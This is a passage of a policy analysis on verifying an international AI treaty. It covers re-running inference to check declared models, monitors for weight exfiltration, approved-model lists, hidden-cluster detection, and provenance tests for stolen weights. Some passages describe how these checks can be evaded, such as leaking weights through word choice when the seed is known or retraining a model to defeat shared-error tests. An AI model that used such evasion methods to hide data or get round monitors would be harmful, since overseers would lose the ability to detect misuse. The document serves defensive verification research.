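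Inspectors can find out whether a declared model produced an answer by giving it the same input again. The randomness in a model's answers comes from a random-number program, which always produces the same sequence from the same starting number, called a seed. Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025), in *DiFR*, built a method on this fact. In a treaty, it could work as follows:

1. The operator declares the model, its number format, its settings and the seed for each answer.
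2. The operator stores every prompt and answer.
3. Inspectors pick some of the answers at random.
4. A trusted computer runs the declared model on each prompt and answer together. This is faster than writing the answer again.
5. For each position in the answer, the computer uses the seed to work out which token the declared model should have chosen.
6. It measures how far the operator's token fell short of that choice and averages the result over many tokens.
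7. Inspectors compare the average with the range they have measured for honest operation.

A common way to choose a token is to add a random number to each token's raw score and take the highest total:

total = raw score + T × random number

gap = highest total − total for the operator's token

T is the temperature. Suppose T is 1, "cough" has a raw score of 2.0 and "rash" has 1.3, and the seed gives them random numbers of 0.3 and 1.4. The totals are 2.3 and 2.7, so the declared model should have chosen "rash". The gap is 0 if the operator's answer contains "rash" and 0.4 if it contains "cough". A different model would give different raw scores and would often choose another token, even with the same seed.

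Even honest answers don't match perfectly. Chips round after each addition, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total and change which of two nearly tied tokens is chosen. Karvonen and colleagues found that more than 98% of tokens still matched.

### How often the check is wrong

In tests on three models with 8 to 30 billion parameters, Karvonen and colleagues could distinguish a model from a copy compressed to 4 bits almost perfectly after about 300 tokens. Detecting subtler changes, such as a compressed KV cache, took 1,000 to 5,000 tokens. The method sometimes missed the smallest changes, such as a slightly higher temperature, when the honest examples came from several types of chip. A completely different model should be easier to recognise than a compressed copy of the right one.

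False alarms add up when inspectors check millions of answers. Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr (2026), in *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration*, re-ran honest answers from four models. Only 0.40% to 1.75% of tokens differed, but 41% to 87% of answers contained at least one difference, so an alarm for any difference would be useless. Their monitor instead gives more weight to differences that rounding is unlikely to explain. It starts with an evidence score of 1 and updates it after each answer:

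new score = old score × (1 + λ × (A − q))

A is 1 if the answer contains a suspicious difference and 0 otherwise. q is a cautious estimate of how often honest answers contain one, and λ sets how much each answer counts. If q is 0.1 and λ is 5, a suspicious answer multiplies the score by 5.5 and a clean one halves it. The alarm sounds when the score reaches 200, and four suspicious answers in a row would be enough to trigger it. However long the inspectors watch, the chance that honest traffic reaches 200 is at most one in 200. Allowing for an equal chance that q was set too low raises the limit on the lifetime false-alarm rate to 1%. The full version averages seven such scores, each for a different size of difference.

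Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues tested the monitor on servers that leaked data through their choice of words. It raised no false alarms in 1,000 simulated streams of honest answers for each model. The monitor typically caught the leak within 6 to 14 answers when the attacker did not know the seed, but it often missed slow leaks when the attacker did.

Re-running would therefore also slow weight theft. In *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*, Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025) estimated that it would increase the time needed to steal a one-terabyte model by hiding it in ordinary answers from about one day to more than 200. The false-alarm rate is unclear, because the abstract puts it below 1% and the introduction puts it at 0.01%. When Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues set an alarm to sound at the first token that this method rated dangerous, nearly every honest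 stream triggered it within 250 answers. The method needs a better way to combine evidence before inspectors could rely on it.

Exact matching would avoid most of these statistics, because the check would become pass or fail. In *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, Cankaya (2026) found that repeated runs agreed to the last bit if the chip type, software, number format and division of the model between chips stayed the same. The number of conversations that the chips process together must also match, so the operator has to log it at every step. Cankaya also wrote a program that reproduced the results of four Nvidia chip types on an ordinary processor.

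The exceptions are a few compressed formats whose software adds numbers in an unpredictable order. Cankaya tested only Nvidia chips, and the full reproduction used a model with just 4 billion parameters. Inspectors in China would need similar work on Huawei's chips.

The number of checks depends on how much cheating the inspectors want to rule out, and not on the size of the data centre. If a share f of the records is false and inspectors check k of them, then:

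chance of finding at least one false record = 1 − (1 − f)^k

In *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026) calculate that 3,200 checks would have a 96% chance of exposing an operator that falsified one record in 1,000. About 300 checks would be enough if the operator falsified one in 100. The calculation assumes that each check is reliable and that the operator has not left any work out of the records.

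### Alternatives to re-running

*Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) compares re-running with other methods by what each requires people to trust. A secure enclave is a sealed part of a chip that signs a statement of which program and model it ran. Enclaves are fast, but inspectors must trust the chip's maker. *Beyond Training* (2026) estimates that companies could comply within two to three years with a rule requiring enclaves for inference. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) is more cautious, citing an earlier finding that enclaves cannot yet support detailed checks unless someone sees the customer's code or data.

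A zero-knowledge proof shows that a computation was correct without revealing its contents. It requires no trust in the chips, but it is extremely slow. Karvonen and colleagues cite a system that would take about 18 days to prove a 2,000-token answer from a model with 13 billion parameters. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026) reduces the work by proving only a random sample of the model's layers. For now, re-running the computation is more practical for large models.

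### Lists of approved models

Re-running shows only that the operator used the model it declared. A state could declare a stolen model under a new name and pass every check. Inspectors would therefore need a list of approved models, with a hash of each weights file. A hash is a short code computed from a file, and changing even one weight changes the hash. A state could easily evade a list of banned models by slightly altering a stolen model, but the altered copy would not match anything on an approved list.

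To add a model to the list, a state would have to show where the model came from, for example with the records of an approved training run. According to *Seal, Then Sample*, the list should include not just the weights but also the software version, the rules for choosing tokens and the program that divides text into tokens, because all of these affect the output.

The list could also limit what operators do with each model. A treaty might allow weak models for any purpose and frontier models only in services that block certain requests. Inspectors would not have to judge individual conversations, but the control would be crude. For example, an agent doing banned AI research may send requests that look like ordinary programming. To check the purpose directly, a program would have to read a sample of prompts and answers, and the program would still make mistakes.

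### Protecting secrets between rivals

A company would not want to show a foreign government its weights or its customers' conversations. Cankaya and colleagues propose placing recording devices on every cable between the data centre and the outside world. The devices hash all the traffic and send inspectors only the hashes. When inspectors choose a hash to check, the operator must deliver the matching data to a sealed facility, where a computer re-runs the work without showing the data to the inspectors. The operator cannot substitute other data because its hash would not match. If a stolen model's answers left through these cables, the operator would have to find a declared model that could have produced them.

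Rivals may not trust each other's chips to do the recording, because a manufacturer or an intelligence agency could build in a hidden flaw that leaks secrets or falsifies results. A software update can't remove such a flaw. Cankaya and colleagues cite a survey that concluded that no single inspection technique gives enough assurance against a highly capable state.

Their design therefore lets each side use its own processors. A glass splitter, which contains no electronics, copies the light signal in a cable so that both sides can read it. The operator can check that the inspectors' device sends out only the correct hashes. Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as a small team of engineers for a few months, plus inexpensive parts. They do not estimate the cost of a full system, which would also need guards and cameras to make sure nobody carried data out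 another way.

The sealed facility is harder to arrange. Scher and Thiergart call computing infrastructure that both sides trust "a tall order". The facility would hold copies of the most capable models, at least during checks, so it would be a target for theft. A very low cap on outgoing data would help prevent this, and the facility could work under such a cap because it has to send out little more than the result of each check.

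### What inspectors could miss

With these methods in place, a state would find it hard to run a stolen model in declared data centres for long. The main exception is work whose results never leave the building, since devices on the cables running out of it would not record that work. Inspectors would have to detect it by accounting for the chips' time.

The checks don't cover undeclared clusters. Koopmanschap and Barten concluded in July 2026 that satellites reliably find sites above about 10 megawatts, or roughly 10,000 H100-equivalents, but may miss smaller ones. The clearest sign is cooling equipment. A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents needs large cooling towers or chillers, which are unusual for such a small building. A site with 1,000 has cooling equipment like that of a hospital or hotel, and one with 100 fits in a 12-metre container.

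The limit comes from a single open study, in which a program found every site above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four below that size. Intelligence agencies may do better, but Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out a deliberately hidden site with as many as 100,000 H100-equivalents.

One copy of a model with a trillion weights fits on 16 H100s, so a cluster that can run it may be 1/625 the size of the smallest site that satellites can reliably detect. The table shows how much larger the search becomes when it has to cover smaller clusters. The data-centre counts are estimates that Koopmanschap and Barten cite, and include sites with no AI chips. There appears to be no published estimate of inspection costs, so the last column assumes $10,000 per visit.

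| Smallest site to find | Places to check worldwide | Cost of one visit to each |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 H100-equivalents | 335 to 1,325 data centres | $3 million to $13 million |
| 100 H100-equivalents | 10,000 to 30,000 data centres | $100 million to $300 million |
| 16 H100-equivalents | Possibly millions of ordinary buildings | $10 billion per million buildings |

### Smaller clusters or less memory

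Negotiators could respond by lowering the number of chips allowed in an exempt cluster or by limiting its memory. A trillion weights at 4 bits each take up 500 gigabytes, slightly more than the 480 gigabytes of memory in six H100s.

For H100s, a limit of six chips and a limit of 480 gigabytes have the same effect, but they differ for newer chips. Four H200s have no more arithmetic speed than four H100s, so a limit on computing power would miss them, even though their 564 gigabytes of memory could hold the model. A memory limit would cover them. It would also allow larger clusters of low-memory chips, which are less useful for running large models.

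Nobody has counted these machines. For illustration, suppose that 1% of the world's 20 million H100-equivalents are in separate servers with eight H100s, and another 0.5% are in separate servers with four H200s. If inspectors visited each newly covered site once a year at $10,000 per visit, the two rules would compare as follows.

| | Exempt up to six H100-equivalents | Exempt up to 480 gigabytes |
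|---|---|---|
| Server with eight H100s | Monitored | Monitored |
| Server with four H200s | Exempt | Monitored |
| Additional sites | 25,000 | 50,000 |
| Yearly cost of visits | $250 million | $500 million |

The memory limit costs more in this example, but it covers the machines that matter. Neither rule would stop someone from running a small distilled model on a single chip, and an operator could still run a large model slowly by keeping part of it in ordinary server memory.

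Both rules also depend on owners declaring their machines. Inspectors would have the right to check small clusters, but no way to find the ones a state hides. Koopmanschap and Barten think tracking new chips from the factory would work for clusters of any size, because only a few companies make the chips. But they estimate that on the order of a million chips already sold are unaccounted for.

### Privacy and commerce

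More than a billion people use AI, and monitoring inference could let governments see their conversations. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) support verification but warn that it could expose sensitive information, slow innovation and concentrate power. The operator would also have to store the conversations for as long as inspectors might want to check them, and they would be at the same risk of theft as records kept to detect distillation.

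Sampling partly addresses this objection. If a provider generates a billion answers a day and inspectors check 3,200 of them, each answer has about a one in 310,000 chance of being checked. Someone who gets ten answers a day would have about a 1% chance of having one checked in a year. A computer in the sealed facility would re-run the sampled answers, so nobody would need to read the text. A treaty could require only these checks and leave the purpose of individual conversations unexamined, which would protect privacy but miss some misuse of approved models.

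Companies have other reasons to object. They update their serving software often, and each change could require a new entry in the list of approved models and new measurements of honest operation. False alarms could also interrupt a lawful service. With a lifetime false-alarm rate of 1%, inspectors monitoring 1,000 separate services should expect up to ten false alarms. The extra computing is a smaller problem. Re-running 3,200 answers out of a billion takes almost no capacity, and Cankaya's method avoids the roughly 20% slowdown caused by an earlier way of making results repeatable.

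Baker and colleagues would limit the intrusion by monitoring only operations that use thousands of chips for several months, and would require several parties to approve any enforcement action. This protects most private users, but lowering the exemption to catch stolen models would extend inspections to some of them, such as a hospital or law firm that bought its own eight-chip server to keep its data private. Inspectors could limit themselves to checking the hash of the weights file, without recording any conversations, but the owner could load a different model as soon as they left.

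## Treaty duties on securing, holding and tracing weights

Checking every machine that could run a stolen model would be expensive and intrusive, so negotiators may also want rules for the models. A treaty could require states to protect frontier weights, register them, refuse stolen ones and report thefts. The draft by Scher and colleagues contains none of these duties, but some of its rules for chips could serve as templates.

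### A minimum standard of security

Companies have a commercial reason to protect their weights, but it is too weak for a treaty to rely on. The theft of a model may lose a company some customers, but it also weakens the protection that the cap was meant to give every treaty member. A treaty could therefore set a minimum security standard for anyone who holds frontier weights, including governments and the treaty's own technical body. SL5, the strictest of RAND's five security levels, is the obvious target. The leading companies were only at about SL3 in 2026, so negotiators would have to set later dates for SL4 and SL5. Until then, companies could reduce the risk of theft by keeping fewer copies at fewer sites.

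A security duty would also close a loophole. Without one, a state could let an ally copy a model and then claim the model was stolen.

Compliance would be difficult to check. Inspectors who assess a site's defences would also learn where they are weak, which is a problem because the draft gives American and Chinese inspectors the leading role. Inspectors from a third country might be more acceptable. Strong security also makes other inspections harder, because a windowless building with no outside network connection looks much like a secret AI project.

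The draft's rules on intelligence gathering also conflict with a duty to secure weights. They allow states to verify compliance by "national technical means", which the draft defines to include cyber capabilities, and forbid members to interfere with one another's use of them. These methods must respect international law, but a state caught inside a rival's network could still claim it was looking for a banned training run. A treaty with a security duty would need explicit wording that companies may always block intruders and that copying weights never counts as verification.

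### A register of frontier models

The draft requires each state to register the location, type, quantity and serial numbers of the chips in its covered clusters, to update the register at least every 90 days, and to give 14 days' notice before moving chips.

A similar register for models could list each frontier model, its developer, the sites that hold authorised copies and the hash of each version's weights file. It would not contain the weights. As a modest first step towards a full treaty, Scher and colleagues propose that the United States and China exchange yearly confidential reports on their most consequential AI systems, covering capabilities, hardware and data centres but excluding weights and algorithms.

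A model register would be less complete than a chip register. Inspectors can compare a chip register with the chips they find because each chip is in only one place, but weights can be copied any number of times. A model register would therefore list the lawful copies without showing how many exist in total. It would still help investigators, because any copy not on the register would be a breach, and the hash would prove which version the owner had on a given date.

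Thieves could also use the register to find the weights. States could instead deposit only the hashes, from which nobody can reconstruct the weights, and reveal the locations to inspectors if a dispute arose.

### Possession and notice of theft

A ban on possessing stolen models would be easier to enforce than a ban on stealing them, because the victim would not have to prove who broke in. The ban could cover keeping, running, adapting and passing on a stolen model. Anyone who discovered they had one would have to report it, which would give innocent buyers a way to comply.

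Leaks are harder to handle because a thief could publish the weights anonymously and then claim to have downloaded them like everyone else. Punishing everyone who downloaded a leaked model would be unrealistic, but a treaty could keep the ban in force for governments and operators of large clusters.

The draft already requires a state that discovers an illegal training run to report and halt it. A similar duty to report thefts would let other companies check for the same weakness and let inspectors look for the model on declared chips. The deadline could be short, like those in the draft's dispute process, which gives an accused state 36 hours to acknowledge a complaint and five days to explain itself. But it could start only when the owner discovered the theft, possibly years later. Owners may also hide thefts for fear of lawsuits and embarrassment, so the penalty for hiding a theft should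 be heavier than the penalty for weak security.

A theft notice could also warn the thief. The draft's technical body must pass all the compliance information it receives to the United States and China, unfiltered. If one of them had stolen the model, it would learn that the victim had noticed, and it could then move its copy. Theft notices would therefore need an exception to this rule, and could perhaps go first to officials from a third country.

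A ban on holding stolen models would also help whistleblowers. The draft offers protection and asylum to people who report violations or activities that pose a serious risk of human extinction. Without the ban, an engineer who revealed a stolen model might not qualify.

### The deletion problem

A state that breaks the ban might offer to delete the stolen model, but it could not prove it had done so. Barnett calls verifiable deletion an unsolved problem, even for the model's own developer. Training spreads copies of the weights across many chips, and the developer regularly saves snapshots of the weights, called checkpoints.

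Standard training of a model with a trillion weights needs the memory of about 200 H100s, so a run on 10,000 H100s could hold up to 50 copies at once. If the developer also saved a checkpoint every six hours for three months, it would create about 360 more files, most of them of an unfinished model. The deletion would fail if even one backup of the final version were forgotten or hidden.

Tamper-proof records of the training would not solve the problem. Barnett warns that someone might extract the weights through a side-channel attack, which infers data from physical traces such as a chip's power use. The developer, whose honesty the rival wants to check, could do this much more easily than an outsider because it controls the hardware.

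Inspectors can watch a state destroy a missile and then count the ones that remain. The draft applies the same method to chips, with certificates for chips destroyed under supervision. Inspectors could also watch a state delete a weights file, but they couldn't tell from this whether other copies exist. Deletion would still leave thieves fewer places to steal from. For dangerous models that have already been trained, Barnett recommends at least monitoring the developer's inference and watching for weights leaving its systems.

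### Acting before a dangerous model exists

Barnett concludes that a compute cap protects most if it takes effect before anyone trains a "catastrophically dangerous" model. The term covers models that can directly cause catastrophic harm, models that can substantially help develop such a model, and models that someone could modify to do either.

In *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, Scher (2025) compared AI development to driving towards a cliff in fog, but knew of no dangerous model as of August 2025.

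The models of late 2026 are much closer to meeting Barnett's definition, and may already meet it. AI now writes most of the leading companies' code and does a growing share of their research. It is a matter of judgement whether that is "substantial" help towards a dangerous model, but the definition also includes models that a thief could adapt to give such help. By this standard, a treaty signed now would probably come too late to rely on a training cap alone.

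A cap would still slow the development of stronger models, which is its main purpose, but the treaty would need rules for existing weights from its first day. Negotiators could choose a narrower definition that covered only direct harm. This might leave them more time, but they might recognise such a model only after someone had trained it.

### Showing that one model comes from another

To enforce a ban on possession, investigators must be able to show where a model came from. Matching hashes prove that two weights files are identical, but an altered copy has a different hash, so investigators would have to compare the weights themselves. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (2025) did this for 210 pairs of open-weight models and identified every related pair, even when one model had been heavily fine-tuned. The method tests whether two models began training from the same random weights,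 so it would not normally reveal distillation, in which the student has its own starting weights.

Investigators who can only query a suspect model can look for shared errors. Zhang, Safronov and Martin (2026), in *Stemma*, did so in three steps:

1. They gave the original model 3,000 multiple-choice questions, with the options in several orders.
2. They selected 40 questions on which it firmly chose the same wrong answer and an unrelated model rarely did.
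3. They gave those questions to the suspect and counted how often it made the same choice.

In one comparison, a related model matched the original on 39 of 40 questions, and an unrelated model matched it on 10. An older method measures how often two models predict the same next word. *Witness Overlap* (2026) tested this method on 160 pairs of related models and 2,400 pairs of unrelated ones.

Another test uses the order of the training data. Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues (*Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference*, 2025) found that models memorize recent examples slightly better than earlier ones, and that models derived from them keep this pattern. If the owner shuffled its data at random, an unrelated model would show the same pattern only by chance, so investigators can calculate the exact probability of a coincidence. That probability was about one in 100 million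 or less for all but six of more than 40 derived models. The test also revealed that the documentation of one widely used research model named the wrong training data.

The owner needs its own training records for this test but could limit what it shows outsiders. Kuditipudi and colleagues suggest revealing the order of only some documents, such as Wikipedia pages, which would suit rivals who do not want to share their data.

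Marks in a model's output are another source of evidence. An ordinary text watermark does little against a thief, because the owner's software adds it while choosing words, and the thief can use other software. In *WoE Wrote It?*, te Lintelo, Wu and Picek (2026) put the mark into the weights instead. Their method works on mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only a few of many small sub-networks called experts. They trained a few secretly chosen experts to favour certain words, which reduced the models' accuracy by 0.4% on average. The owner can run a suspect text through its own copy of the model, find where those experts would have acted, and check whether the favoured words appear there too often. The owner must add the mark before the theft, so a treaty could make it part of the security standard.

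An ordinary watermark can still help to reveal distillation. Chang, Elsahar and colleagues (2026), in *Watermark Basins*, compared a suspected student's text with text that the teacher had marked using its real secret key and many decoy keys. The chance of a coincidence is:

p = (1 + decoy keys that match at least as well as the real one) ÷ (1 + all decoy keys)

With 999 decoys, the strongest possible result is one in 1,000. *Poster* (2026), a small preliminary study, completely separated distilled models from independent ones without using a watermark.

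| Test | What the accuser needs | Derived models found | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared errors (Zhang and colleagues) | Answers to chosen questions | 88% | 1% |
| Similar predictions (*Witness Overlap*) | Answers to chosen questions | 91% | 0.04% |
| Mark in the weights (te Lintelo and colleagues) | Text only | 92.5%, or 60% to 66% after fine-tuning and 79% to 81% after distillation | 1% |
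| Watermark in the teacher's answers (Chang and colleagues) | Answers to chosen questions | 45% to 79%, depending on the watermark's settings | 0.1% |

These rates depend heavily on the conditions of each test. The older method that found 91% of related pairs in *Witness Overlap* found only 19% in the tests by Zhang and colleagues, at a 1% false-alarm rate. One reason is that many of those tests queried the original model with plain text and the suspect model in a chat format. When both received plain text, the best of the older methods found 82%.

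A 1% false-alarm rate is also too high for a serious accusation. If investigators compared a stolen model with 100 unrelated ones, the chance of at least one false match would be 1 − 0.99^100, or 63%, assuming independent errors. At a 0.1% false-alarm rate, it would be about 10%. *Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models* (2026) criticises earlier methods for having no proven limit on such errors. Its own method produces a short list of likely sources and lets investigators set the limit in advance. With 50 candidates, two of them genuine sources, the list averaged 2.1 models and had 96% coverage.

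No test in the table involved a state trying to hide a frontier model. Zhang and colleagues tested models with at most 14 billion parameters, and the owner of a suspect model could evade their method by retraining the model on similar questions. They advise against using their results as the only basis for enforcement.

Even a certain match between weights would show only that a state had a copy, not who stole it. Likewise, a watermark in a student model would show that its developer had trained it on the teacher's text, which the developer might have found on the public internet.

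### Models that a state never releases

If a state uses a stolen model in secret, investigators cannot query it. They might still obtain some of the model's text, such as code used in a cyber attack. The mark that te Lintelo and colleagues developed could then help, if the owner had added it in time.

Training-order tests that examine text are much weaker than tests that query the model. One version needs several hundred thousand tokens of text. Another can work with a few hundred, but the owner must retrain parts of its model for comparison. In small experiments, the second version stopped working once the suspect had fine-tuned the model on a number of documents equal to 1% of the original training set. For a model trained on 15 trillion tokens, that would be about 150 billion tokens. If the model had 32 billion active parameters, the fine-tuning would take about 3 × 10^22 FLOP, less than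 a third of the draft's post-training limit.

Most evidence would therefore have to come from intelligence, such as traces of the break-in, intercepted messages or an informant. The accuser might be unwilling to show this evidence, as the Cox committee was unwilling to show its classified evidence in 1999. A sudden jump in a state's capabilities would be weak evidence of theft, because the state's own research could explain it.

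A direct comparison of weights would be the most convincing proof. A treaty could give the accuser a right to one if the accuser had credible evidence that a theft occurred and of where the copy is held. The accused might refuse for honest reasons, such as protecting a secret model of its own, so refusal should not count as proof, though it could lead to closer monitoring. If the accuser does not know where the copy is, the treaty must either accept intelligence as sufficient proof or leave some thefts unpunished.

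### How inspections can expose weights

A state could use a right to compare weights for spying, by falsely accusing a rival to get access to its model. The draft has some protections against abuse. Each state faces at most 20 challenge inspections a year, and both the accuser and the accused must approve the inspectors. At training sites, inspectors may not take away data or storage devices.

Other parts of the draft are less carefully written. If the model copies that the technical body collects count as compliance information, the body must pass them to the United States and China. That would contradict the draft's rule against giving states access to models they did not train, and a rival could obtain the weights through the treaty.

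To protect weights, negotiators could exclude them from the information that the technical body shares. They could also keep each model on its owner's premises and let inspectors take away only their test results. Comparing two secret models is harder because either at least one has to leave its owner's site or both owners have to trust a shared site.

### Responding to a proven breach

The draft lets its Executive Council respond to violations by increasing monitoring, requiring a state to give up AI hardware or calling for sanctions. The Council can also recommend "Protective Actions", which range from cyber sabotage to military strikes. But either the United States or China could veto a finding against itself. Excluding the accused state from the vote would remove that veto, though both countries might reject such a rule.

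Nobody can reliably take back a stolen model, so most useful responses would limit what the thief can do with it. Removing chips would reduce the number of copies the thief could run. If China gave up 90% of its estimated 1.8 million H100-equivalents, the remaining 180,000, running at 10% of peak performance, could still support about 5.4 million agents with 32 billion active parameters each. This penalty would limit economic use of the model far more than it would limit use for weapons or cyber work.

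Military force is a poor response to weight theft. The draft allows Protective Actions only to prevent the development or deployment of superintelligence, and possession of a stolen model may not meet that condition. The action must also stop once the coalition verifies that the threat is gone. Inspectors can verify this for a disabled data centre but not for stolen weights, because they cannot confirm that a state has no copy of a file. Sanctions that end only when the thief deletes the weights would have the same problem. Governments would do better to end them on a condition that inspectors can check, such as continued access to the thief's data centres.
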